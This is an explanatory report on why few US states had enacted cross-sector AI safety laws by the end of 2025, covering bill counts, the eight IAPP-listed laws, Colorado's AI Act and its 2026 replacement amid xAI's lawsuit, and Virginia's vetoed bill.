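# Why few US states had placed cross-sector safety duties on private AI developers by the end of 2025

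## What counts as a cross-sector safety law, and how many there are

State law is the main source of rules on artificial intelligence in the United States. Congress has passed no general AI statute, while lawmakers in all fifty states introduced AI bills in 2025. They introduced 1,208, up from 634 in 2024, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a review by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState. Of the 2025 bills, 144 became law. Most of these deal with a single use of AI, such as fake sexual images or chatbots that offer therapy, or with the government's own use of it. Very few apply to private AI companies regardless of the industry their systems serve. By 31 December 2025, governors had signed eight such laws, in five states. Three of them require the companies that build AI systems to assess, reduce or report harm, and none of those three was in force on that date.

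### How a state bill becomes law

In every state except Nebraska, which has a single chamber, a bill must pass two chambers and then go to the governor, who can sign or veto it. A legislature can override a veto, usually with a two-thirds vote, but seldom does. Most bills fail before they reach the governor, often because a committee never votes on them. Reinvent Albany's *One in Nine Bills Introduced by NYS Legislature Becomes Law* (2025) found that about half of all New York bills in 2023 and 2024 had a sponsor in only one house and so could not pass, and that the governor signed 11 per cent of all bills.

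Some legislatures also have little time to pass bills. Those of Utah, Virginia and Wyoming meet for 60 days or less a year, according to LexisNexis' *Differences Among State Legislatures*. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold no regular sessions in even-numbered years, according to Ballotpedia's *The State Legislative Decade*, so a Texas bill that failed in 2025 would normally have to wait until 2027.

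States can regulate AI companies without federal permission because the US Constitution leaves them a general power to protect their residents' health, safety and welfare. They use this power to regulate out-of-state firms that do business with those residents. Overriding state law (preemption) requires a federal law. In July 2025 Congress passed a large budget act without a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and in December President Trump signed an executive order on the subject, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Update* (2026). An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, so the states' laws still stood at the end of 2025.

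### Four kinds of law

State AI laws usually distinguish developers, which build AI systems, from deployers, which use them in their business. A firm that trains a model to rank job applications is a developer, and a supermarket chain that screens applicants with that model is a deployer. A company that uses its own model is both.

A cross-sector law applies to AI systems regardless of the industry that builds or uses them. The standard list of such laws comes from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) excludes laws that bind only government, only create a task force, or cover only one sector. It therefore omits New York City's rule on hiring algorithms and an Illinois statute on AI in employment.

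A law can be cross-sector even if it binds only a few companies. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024) explains its idea of breadth with a test from privacy law, under which a statute is narrow if its thresholds catch only a handful of firms. California's SB 53 would be narrow under that test because it covers only a few developers of very large models. The IAPP still lists it, which is reasonable because a frontier model can be used in any industry.

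A safety duty is a legal obligation to assess, reduce or report harm from an AI system. A duty to label the system, or to tell people they are dealing with one, does not count. The cross-sector laws fall into four kinds.

Frontier laws apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the California and New York statutes identify by a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The statutes address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. Large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they test for dangerous capabilities and secure their models, and must report serious incidents to the state.

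High-risk laws cover AI systems that play a substantial part in deciding who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. They bind deployers as well as developers. The typical duties are to take reasonable care against discrimination, carry out impact assessments, and give people an explanation and an appeal.

Other laws ban specific uses, such as developing AI with the intent to push people towards self-harm or crime. These bans may prevent harm, but a company without that intent has no ongoing duty to test its system or report on it.

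Disclosure rules require a company to tell people when they are talking to a machine, when software made an image, or what data went into a model. A company can comply fully without making its system safer. Only the frontier and high-risk laws contain safety duties.

### Why the counts differ

Published totals for 2025 range from 56 to 1,208 bills and from six to 219 laws, because the organisations counting them were asking different questions.

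The 219 comes from a database at Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab. As of 11 August, it held 1,065 state bills active in 2025, of which governors had signed 21 per cent, according to *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025). That paper, written for the Consumer Federation of America to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws, used the figures to show that most bills do not become law. MultiState counted 144 laws out of 1,208 bills, or 12 per cent, although it also defines the subject widely. Its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) includes laws on self-driving cars, facial recognition, study committees and budget items. MultiState also merges New York's paired bills, one for each house, when it counts laws but not when it counts introductions, which lowers the rate a little. The Vanderbilt figure is probably higher because the database admits more laws that mention AI only in passing.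 Timing does not explain the difference, since Vanderbilt had the larger number of laws months before the year ended.

Only 28 of MultiState's 144 laws, or 19 per cent, place a specific mandate on private developers or deployers. Those 28 laws represent 2.3 per cent of the bills introduced.

*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), written for the non-profit research group Future of Privacy Forum, tracked only bills likely to affect private AI companies, directly or through government purchasing. It left out most changes to criminal law, along with bills on elections, housing and schools. It counted 210 bills in 42 states and reported about 20 as enacted. However, "enacted" included any bill that had passed both chambers, and nine of the 20 were still waiting for a governor's decision in California or New York. Three of those nine do not appear in the Future of Privacy Forum's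 later list of laws, *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026), so the final figure was nearer 17, or 8 per cent. In a supplement, Gluck and colleagues also sorted the National Conference of State Legislatures' longer list of 1,033 bills and found that about 30 per cent would have put any obligation on industry.

The IAPP's tracker is the narrowest because it also excludes sectoral laws. Winters and Weiland report that in July 2025 it listed 56 bills, six of which had become law. The IAPP listed seven laws by October and eight by March 2026, all signed before the end of 2025.

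Other tallies fall in between. *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, counts 159 new AI laws. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, counts 73 in 27 states. A claim about "state AI laws" is hard to interpret without knowing which list it uses.

Most of the laws states passed were narrower. Of MultiState's 144 laws, 67 deal with deepfakes, the realistic fake images, video or audio that AI can produce, and most of these punish the person who misuses the tool. Another 22 regulate only public bodies. California police, for example, must disclose when they have used AI to write a report. A further 27 impose no mandate at all, including one that creates a study group in Mississippi and one that allows tests of self-driving vehicles in Connecticut. The remaining 28 bind private companies, mostly in one trade or for one product, with health care and chatbots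 the most common subjects. Several of these narrow laws do contain safety duties. New York requires companies that offer an AI companion to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to crisis services, and California has a similar rule. But such laws cover only one kind of product, so they place no duties on a developer for other uses of its models.

### The eight laws

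The IAPP's tracker marks each law with the types of obligation it contains, but these marks do not show which laws impose a safety duty. The tracker treats voluntary measures, which a company may adopt in return for protection from liability, the same way as mandatory ones (IAPP, 2025). The table below therefore sorts the laws by what they require.

| Law | Kind | Whom it binds | Effective date, as of the end of 2025 |
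|---|---|---|---|
| Utah SB 149 (2024) | Disclosure | Developers and deployers | 1 May 2024 |
| Utah SB 226 (2025) | Disclosure | Mainly deployers | 7 May 2025 |
| California AB 2013 (2024) | Disclosure | Developers of generative AI | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 942 (2024) | Disclosure | Developers of generative AI with over a million monthly users | 2 August 2026 |
| Texas HB 149 (2025) | Bans on named uses | Developers, deployers and distributors | 1 January 2026 |
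| Colorado SB 205 (2024) | High-risk systems | Developers and deployers | June 2026, after a delay |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier models | Frontier developers | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Frontier models | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027, under amendments agreed with the governor |

Half of the laws on the list are disclosure laws. California's AB 2013 covers generative AI, which produces text, images, video or sound. A developer must post a summary of the training data on its website before offering such a system to Californians. The text in CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024) lists twelve items the summary must include, among them the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected the data, and whether it used synthetic data. The duty covers systems released since January 2022. It exempts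 systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and systems built for national defence and supplied only to the federal government. The law does not require developers to test the model or change the data.

California's SB 942 is meant to help people tell AI-made media from real media. It applies to any company whose generative system has more than a million monthly users and is open to people in the state. Under the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), such a company must offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether its system made or altered an image, video or recording. It must give users the option of a visible label and, as far as technically feasible, embed a hidden one that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. If the company licenses the system to someone who then disables the hidden label, it must revoke the licence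 within 96 hours of finding out. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The act was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a second law, AB 853, delayed it to 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) reports that the rules took effect that day.

Utah's earlier law, SB 149, imposed lighter duties. It required members of certain licensed professions, such as mental health providers, to tell clients, without being asked, that they were dealing with generative AI. Other businesses, such as telemarketers, have to disclose this only when asked. The law also makes clear that fraud committed with AI is still fraud. In 2025, SB 226 narrowed the disclosure rule. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, professionals now need to volunteer the disclosure only in "high-risk" interactions, where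 they collect sensitive information such as health or financial data, or give advice that a person may rely on for a significant decision. The maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, and a business whose AI identifies itself as AI gets a safe harbour.

Utah's SB 226 uses the term "high-risk" to determine when a notice is due, whereas in Colorado's act the term triggers a duty of reasonable care, supported by impact assessments and a risk-management programme. The IAPP codes SB 226 as binding only deployers, but the statute refers to "suppliers", which covers sellers whether or not they deal directly with the consumer, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). The statute might therefore cover a developer that sells through others.

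Texas's law is the hardest to classify. It bans AI for a short list of purposes, and it lets the state's attorney general demand documents about a system's data, evaluations and safeguards during an inquiry. The IAPP observes that this assumes companies keep such records. The law therefore gives companies an incentive to keep records, but that is weaker than a duty to assess harm, so the law belongs with the bans.

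That leaves three laws with safety duties: Colorado's, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. None was in force on 31 December 2025. SB 53 took effect the next day, together with AB 2013 and the Texas law. Colorado's legislature had postponed its act to June 2026, and New York's was not due to take effect for another year. Of the eight laws, only Utah's two were in force, and both are disclosure rules.

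A different definition could reasonably give seven laws or ten, but it would be difficult to reach thirty. Connecticut's SB 1295, passed in 2025, amends the state's privacy law to require impact assessments when companies profile people for significant decisions, starting in July 2026. It applies across sectors, but it covers AI through rules on personal data, and the IAPP does not count it. MultiState lists California's AB 316 among its broad mandates on developers. That law prevents defendants from arguing in court that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but it does not require precautions before an injury occurs. SB 226 is one of the IAPP's eight laws but is absent from MultiState's November list of laws with private mandates.

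### How much of the scarcity is ordinary

Most state bills fail, whatever their subject. State legislatures introduced more than 135,500 bills in 2025 and enacted nearly 29,000, according to Stowe and Xu's *2025 State Sessions Recap* (2025), written when eight states had yet to adjourn. Those totals give an enactment rate of 21 per cent. The recap's headline rate is 28 per cent, apparently because it averages the states' rates, which gives a small state that passes most of its bills the same weight as New York. LexisNexis' *Why State Legislative Passage Rates Vary* (2020) puts the long-run rate at about 20 per cent over each two-year term, while MultiState puts the average below 15 per cent. AI bills as a whole passed at a rate of 12 per cent by MultiState's count and 21 per cent by Vanderbilt's, so they did about as well as other bills or somewhat worse.

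The 11 per cent enactment rate for broad AI bills (six laws out of 56 bills), which would mean they had kept pace, appears to be inflated by four laws from 2024. The IAPP's October list had seven entries, or six without SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed only at the end of September. Of those six, Colorado's act, Utah's SB 149 and California's AB 2013 and SB 942 date from 2024, and only Utah's SB 226 and Texas's HB 149 were new. Excluding the four older laws from both numbers, the rate by July 2025 was 2 in 52, just under 4 per cent. SB 53 and the RAISE Act later raised it to 4 in 52, or about 8 per cent, if both bills were already on the July list.

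At MultiState's rate of 12 per cent, 52 bills would have produced six laws, and at 21 per cent they would have produced eleven. They produced four, which is two to seven fewer. That shortfall contributed, but a thousand AI bills yielded so few broad rules mainly because only about one in twenty was a cross-sector bill aimed at private companies.

Comparing AI bills with all bills may overstate that shortfall, because many bills are routine. Alex Valdez, a member of Colorado's House, told Stowe and Xu that around 60 per cent of the bills there are clean-ups and updates that hardly anyone opposes, and that the big policy bills, perhaps a hundred a year, are more likely to fail. Broad AI bills belong to the second group. The state where a bill is introduced also matters. In the IAPP's March 2026 list, 20 of the 55 active entries were in Illinois and New York, and New York enacted 12 per cent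 of its bills in 2025. Colorado and Utah, which passed broad AI laws early, had the highest and third-highest enactment rates in the first half of that year, at 74 and 60 per cent, according to Quorum's *2025 State Legislative Trends Report* (2025). Party control has a similar effect. Democrats sponsored three-quarters of the bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's set, and states under full Democratic control passed on average 20 per cent of their bills, against 36 per cent under full Republican control.

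Some of the bills were also still pending, since many legislatures carry bills over from the first year of a two-year term to the second. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) followed 386 AI bills up to October 2025 in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* and found that 80 per cent of those on transparency and trust were still pending. Bills on responsible governance, which they suspect are mostly uncontroversial institution-building, passed at a rate of 39 per cent, compared with 15.5 per cent for transparency.

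The average hides a sharp difference between the two kinds of law that carry safety duties. Among bills on high-risk decision systems, Gluck and colleagues counted five that passed at least one chamber and 19 that never moved past introduction. None of the 24 became a stand-alone law. If each had had an independent 12 per cent chance of doing so, the probability that all would fail would be 0.88 to the power of 24, or about 5 per cent. At a 21 per cent chance each, it would be below half of one per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because the bills were not independent: many shared a model and faced the same opponents. Still, they suggest that ordinary attrition is a poor explanation for this group. Brennen and colleagues count dozens of failed bills against algorithmic discrimination and call the result one of the year's most surprising developments.

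Frontier bills had the opposite record. They made up 2.9 per cent of the Future of Privacy Forum's 210, or about six bills, and two became law. The Forum had a separate category for "AI safety" bills, nearly twice as large, and some of those might belong with the six. Even with those included, frontier bills became law at least as often as the average bill. Few frontier laws existed at the end of 2025 mainly because few legislators had tried to write one.

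## Colorado's AI Act, 2024 to 2026

Colorado's SB 24-205 was the only law on high-risk AI systems that any state had enacted by the end of 2025, and the state has never enforced it. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on 17 May 2024 and asked legislators the same day to reconsider it. They postponed its effective date in August 2025, and in May 2026 they passed a replacement that imposes no duty of care and requires no impact assessments.

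The act's central duty concerned discrimination, not catastrophic accidents or harm in general. A company whose model helped someone build a weapon would not have breached that duty. Neither would a company whose medical software gave every patient the wrong dose, because the error would not single out a protected group.

### What the act required

Coverage depended on the decision an AI system helped make. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) classed a system as high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in one. A consequential decision was one that significantly affected a Colorado resident's access to education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or their price or terms. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and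 could alter its outcome. The act excluded narrow procedural tasks. It also excluded spreadsheets, spam filters and most chatbots, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one.

The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavoured people because of their age, disability, race, religion, sex or another characteristic protected by state or federal law. The word "unlawful" tied the definition to existing civil rights law, and the word "impact" extended it to unintended results. The act exempted systems used only to test for bias and those used only to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The diversity exemption later became a main target of the lawsuit against the act.

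The act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A developer's duty covered only risks from the uses it intended and had contracted for. Proof that a system had discriminated would not have been enough to establish a violation, because the duty was to take sensible precautions. The law presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it had met the act's specific obligations and any rules the attorney general issued, and the attorney general would have had to show otherwise.

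Most of a developer's specific obligations were to disclose information. It had to give its customers a summary of the training data, the system's known limits, the steps it had taken to test for and reduce discrimination, and anything else they needed for their assessments. It also had to post a summary on its website. A deployer had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year and after any substantial modification, and deal with the people affected by the system's decisions.

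Only the attorney general could enforce the act, which gave individuals no right to sue. Each violation counted as an unfair trade practice and carried a $20,000 penalty, according to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the later lawsuit. A company had a defence if it found the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, cured it, and otherwise followed a recognised standard such as the AI risk framework of NIST, the federal standards agency. The act treated insurers and banks already subject to comparable rules as compliant, and it exempted systems that a federal agency had approved.

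### A hiring tool under the act

Suppose a software firm (the developer) sells a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and a retail chain with 400 employees (the deployer) rejects everyone who scores below 60. The tool is high-risk because the act lists employment decisions as consequential and the score can change who gets an interview.

Before the chain can use the tool properly, the software firm has to tell the chain what kind of data the tool learned from, how the firm checked for bias, and how a person should monitor the scores. If the firm's later tests show that the tool has been marking down applicants over 50, the firm has 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knows of. SB 24-205 was more than a labelling law because of this reporting duty and the duty of care behind it.

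The chain has to complete an impact assessment that describes the tool's purpose, analyses the risk of discrimination and lists the steps taken against it. It must repeat the assessment at least once a year and keep the records for three years after it stops using the tool. It must tell applicants about the tool before the decision. If it rejects an applicant, it must give the main reasons, including how much the score contributed and what data went into it. It must also offer the applicant a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human reviewer. If the chain discovers that the tool has discriminated, it too has 90 days to notify the attorney general.

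Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk programme, the impact assessment and the website statement if they did not train the system on their own data, used it as the developer intended and passed on any assessment the developer had supplied. They still owed applicants reasonable care, notice and an appeal. The act had no matching exemption for small developers, so a five-person start-up selling the scoring tool would have had to meet all the developer obligations.

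### Objections and delay, 2024 to 2025

The bill's sponsors introduced it on 10 April 2024, less than a month before the session ended, and according to JD Supra the Senate voted on it on 3 May. Because the bill moved so quickly, much of the argument that would normally come before a vote came afterwards.

Polis set out his reservations in a signing statement, which xAI quotes at length. He worried that state-by-state regulation would produce a patchwork that hampers innovation and deters competition. He also objected that anti-discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent". He urged legislators to re-examine this idea before the act took effect, then scheduled for 1 February 2026.

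The objection about intent is only partly right. Federal employment law already allows claims over practices that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group, and xAI's complaint itself cites one such claim, *Mobley v. Workday*, which concerns AI in hiring. SB 24-205 added a duty to look for such effects in advance. A company that had taken reasonable care was not liable under the act for a bad outcome.

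Business groups objected mainly to the act's cost and its effect on innovation. The US Chamber of Commerce warned that the act could harm useful tools already on the market. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, and the Consumer Technology Association argued that it would hold back innovation. Several provisions addressed the complaint about cost. One impact assessment could cover a group of similar systems, an assessment done under another law could count, and companies could withhold trade secrets. These provisions helped deployers more than developers, though, and small developers had good reason to complain.

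Businesses also objected that the act's terms were vague, and this objection was stronger. To count as a substantial factor, an output must be capable of altering a decision, but the definition also includes "any use" of AI to generate content that serves as a basis for a decision. xAI gives the example of a judge who has an AI system compile a spreadsheet of clerkship applicants with their law schools and grades. The exemption for narrow procedural tasks probably covers this, but an employer could not be sure. The act let the attorney general clarify such points by rule.

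In June 2024, within a month of the signing, Governor Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, issued a public statement promising to revise the act, which Weiser was responsible for enforcing. They agreed that a patchwork of state laws posed "significant challenges" to the technology sector. They defended the act as a way to show federal policymakers how much the states wanted a national framework, and said Colorado did not mean to create one of 50 separate regimes.

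Agreeing on the changes was much harder. In late April 2025 Rodriguez introduced an amending bill, SB 25-318, which died in committee a week later. On 5 May, Polis and Weiser joined a US senator, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver in asking the legislature to delay the act until January 2027. The session ended that week with the act unchanged. By August, Weiser, whose office would enforce the act, was calling it "really problematic".

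Polis then called a special session for August 2025, partly to deal with the act. One bill introduced there, SB 25B-004, would have replaced most of the act with a light transparency scheme, according to xAI. The version that passed moved the effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 and left every obligation unchanged. In October Polis convened a working group to try again to settle what the law should require.

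The working group published a draft bill on 17 March 2026. It removed the requirement to mitigate algorithmic discrimination and narrowed what developers had to disclose. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the framework dropped bias audits and detailed mitigation plans in favour of transparency notices. The draft also made developers liable when a tool produced discriminatory results while a customer was using it as designed. The governor's office claimed that industry and consumer advocates broadly supported the draft. If that is accurate, the advocates gave up the act's preventive duties in return for this liability.

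### The lawsuit and the stay

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026. It is based in California, has no offices in Colorado, and makes the general-purpose model Grok. The company described Grok as a high-risk system under the act because customers can use it to screen CVs or help underwrite mortgages. Its terms for ordinary users forbid high-stakes automated decisions about people, while its terms for business customers do not expressly do so.

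xAI's main claim was that the act violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. It argued that a developer expresses a view when it chooses training data and decides how a model should answer, much as the maker of a video game does. It said that a duty to prevent discriminatory impact would force it to change those choices, and therefore what Grok says, and that users have a right to receive Grok's unaltered answers. xAI also argued that the act favoured one viewpoint because it generally restricted differential treatment but permitted it to promote diversity.

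No court has ruled on these arguments. One weakness is that the duty applied only to uses the developer intended and had contracted for, so xAI could have limited its exposure by adding the ban in its consumer terms to its business contracts, though it would have lost those customers. xAI also argued that it could comply only by altering the training data, the model's architecture or its fine-tuning. But its complaint also lists changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), which requires no retraining. The act excluded any obligation that would infringe freedom of speech, but such a clause gives a company little idea of which obligations are excluded.

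In a separate claim, xAI challenged the disclosure rules as compelled speech. Courts usually judge such rules leniently when they require purely factual and uncontroversial information in advertising. xAI argued that its disclosures would not be advertising, and that what counts as discrimination is one of the most disputed questions in American life. It cited *NetChoice v. Weiser*, a 2025 decision of the same federal district court, in support of strict review. It also suggested that Colorado could test the models itself and publish the results. The compelled-speech claim matters more for other states than the argument about Grok's viewpoint, because most AI laws require some kind of disclosure.

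Other counts alleged that the act was too vague, regulated business outside Colorado, and denied equal protection. On the out-of-state claim, xAI pointed out that the act protected Colorado residents wherever they were, so a single medical decision about a Coloradan visiting a clinic in another state could trigger it. The company accepted that under *National Pork Producers v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision, a state law is not automatically invalid just because it has effects in other states. But it argued that Colorado's act regulated out-of-state transactions directly.

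On 24 April the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the Justice Department's first intervention in a suit against a state AI law. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 had already singled out Colorado's act and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department (2026) alleged that the act violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended disparities between groups while excusing discrimination that promotes diversity. In its complaint, quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), the department argued that companies facing liability would adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

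The same day, the parties jointly asked the court to pause the case. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on 27 April. His order bars Weiser from enforcing the act, or opening an investigation, over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order does not limit this protection to xAI, and it also covers any replacement the legislature passed in the 2026 session. Because Colorado consented, the stay does not indicate how the judge would have decided the constitutional questions.

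### The replacement

With two weeks of the session left, no legislator had introduced a bill to revise the act. State Representative Brianna Titone, one of its original sponsors, told Bloomberg that waiting until the end was "par for the course" on a subject this complicated, and predicted that a rewrite would pass. Rodriguez introduced the revision, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the Senate on 7 May and the House on 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The sponsors this time included Republican senators such as Mark Baisley and Barbara Kirkmeyer.

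The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) still regulates important decisions but requires much less of the companies involved. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Provision | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems that infer outputs from inputs | Any technology that processes personal data and computes an output for use in decisions about individuals |
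| Role in the decision | Assists it and could alter the outcome | More than a minor factor, and affects the outcome |
| Fields | Education, jobs, finance, government services, health care, housing, insurance, legal services | The same, without legal services |
| Duty of reasonable care | Developers and deployers | None |
| Developer's documentation | Includes bias testing and mitigation | Intended uses, training data categories, known limits and risks, instructions, notice of major updates |
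| Developer's public statement | Required | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers, within 90 days | None |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Deployers, with an exemption for small ones | None |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data, appeal with human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days; on request, correction of data and human review if commercially reasonable |
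| Notice that a consumer is dealing with AI | Required unless obvious | None |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only; defence for companies that find and cure violations | Attorney general only; 60 days to cure where possible, until 2030 |
| Liability for discrimination | Left to existing law | Existing law, with fault divided between developer and deployer |

Under the replacement, SB 26-189, if the firm with the scoring tool learns that the tool marks down applicants over 50, it has to describe this known risk in the documents it gives the retail chain. The law does not require the firm to tell the attorney general or to fix the tool. It also does not require the firm to test for bias, and a firm that never tests will have fewer known risks to disclose. The chain no longer has to assess the tool before relying on it. SB 26-189 is therefore closer to the disclosure laws than to the high-risk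 laws, although its rights to correction and human review go beyond disclosure.

A few provisions are broader than before. The definition of the technology no longer depends on whether a system counts as AI, so it can cover an older scoring program that works by fixed rules. The law also drops the partial exemption for small deployers and voids contract terms that would shift one party's liability for its own discriminatory use of these tools to the other party. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, advises companies to check their AI vendor contracts for such terms immediately. A rejected applicant can still sue under the state's existing anti-discrimination law, and the software vendor can no longer use its contract to pass its share of the damages to the company that used the tool.

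Other changes address objections from business. The new text excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human to review, which would exclude the judge's spreadsheet. It exempts most decisions by health-care providers and others covered by the federal medical privacy law, except decisions about employment. Lenders and schools can rely on notices they already give under federal law. The new text also drops the definition of algorithmic discrimination, including the diversity exemption it contained. This removes the basis for much of xAI's viewpoint argument and the Justice Department's equal protection claim. The argument against compelled disclosure could survive, since developers must still produce documents about their systems' risks.

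The order of events makes it hard to credit xAI's lawsuit with the repeal. Before xAI sued, the governor, the attorney general and the chief sponsor had agreed to revise the act, the legislature had delayed it once, and the governor's working group had published a draft without the duty to mitigate discrimination. Polis and Weiser had also requested the eventual start date, January 2027, back in May 2025. The stay of enforcement and the legislature's vote to accept what the governor's side had proposed came after xAI sued.

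The suit may have contributed to that vote. Legislators had failed to agree on a rewrite in the spring of 2025 and again that August, but in 2026, with the federal government in court against the state, they agreed on one within two weeks. They also faced the June deadline, and for the first time they had a draft that was said to satisfy both industry and consumer groups. The rewrite's late introduction is weak evidence of panic, since the original bill was also introduced in the last month of its session, though not quite so close to the end.

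SB 26-189 repeals the old act but, apart from some provisions on rule-making and funding, changes nothing until January 2027, and it did not postpone the old act again. On a literal reading, the duty of reasonable care therefore took effect on 30 June 2026 and will lapse at the end of the year. It has had no practical force, because only the attorney general can enforce it and the court order prevents him from doing so. He had also confirmed that he would not enforce it over the summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

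Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that xAI's challenge could also delay the new law. Weiser's office has until 1 January 2027 to adopt the main rules, and xAI then has 28 days to request an injunction. The court's docket showed no such request as of mid-November 2026. If the office adopts the rules at the deadline, the current order would permanently bar the attorney general from penalising companies for violations during at least the first weeks of 2027. The legislature planned for only a small enforcement effort. It gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

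## Virginia and Connecticut: bills on the Colorado model

Colorado's act was modeled on a comprehensive AI bill that James Maroney, a Democratic state senator, failed to pass in Connecticut in 2024, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. In 2025 legislators in more than a dozen other states introduced similar bills. Virginia's legislature passed its bill, but the governor vetoed it. Connecticut's bill passed the Senate for the second year in a row but again did not get a vote in the House.

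### The lawmakers' working group

The bills resembled each other partly because their sponsors had been meeting. In May 2023 Maroney told Pluribus News that he planned to bring state legislators together to discuss AI, and more than 60 of them began meeting that September. By October 2024 their group, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, had over 200 members from at least 45 states. The Future of Privacy Forum convened the group and ran its meetings, some with outside experts and others only for lawmakers and their staff. Maroney chaired the steering committee, whose other members included Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, Michelle Maldonado of Virginia and Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). All three sponsored bills on high-risk AI in their own states.

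The idea came from privacy law, where technology companies had complained about following a different statute in each state. Maroney wanted legislators to agree on concepts and definitions early and then adapt them locally. In *Open letter why now is the time to act*, published by IAPP, 62 lawmakers from 32 states said they planned to release draft models by the beginning of January 2025, and that a model written by some members did not carry the others' endorsement.

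The bills' wording shows their common origin. Virginia's bill used the same core definition of algorithmic discrimination as Colorado's act, including the exemption for efforts to widen a pool of applicants. The committee version of Connecticut's 2025 bill, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025), also opens with a definition based on unlawful differential treatment.

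Shared text also made the bills easier to oppose together. Free-market organisations objected that they would slow innovation, and consumer groups that a company could escape the duties by having an employee rubber-stamp the AI's output, according to *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for 'hiding' work* from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Workday, the human-resources software company facing a lawsuit over its hiring tool, had endorsed the group's work, but critics concentrated on the Future of Privacy Forum. In January 2025 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute publicly challenged the Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, about its role.

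The Forum withdrew on 25 February. Polonetsky wrote that lawmakers had set the agenda, that no government grant had funded the group, and that the Forum had played no part in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had drafted with a conservative think tank. He said the Forum was leaving to protect its reputation for non-partisanship. The Forum's departure cannot explain the defeat of the Virginia bill, which the legislature had already passed.

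In September 2025 Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy opened another venue for state legislators, the State AI Policy Forum. Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*, describes it as "focused on knowledge building rather than outcomes". It helps legislators understand the technology and the policy options, a more modest aim than producing model bills.

### What Virginia's HB 2094 required

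Maldonado, a Democratic member of Virginia's House of Delegates, introduced HB 2094 in January 2025. The final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), kept Colorado's basic structure. It included the duty of reasonable care and required developers to provide documentation and deployers to run risk programmes, carry out impact assessments and give notices. People had rights to reasons, correction and appeal after an adverse decision only if the decision drew on personal data they had not supplied. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, from 1 July 2026.

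However, the bill covered far fewer systems than Colorado's act. Colorado's act covered a system if its output assisted a decision and could change the result. Virginia's bill covered a system only if its output was the "principal basis" of the decision, which the bill defined as use of the output without human review or "meaningful consideration by a human".

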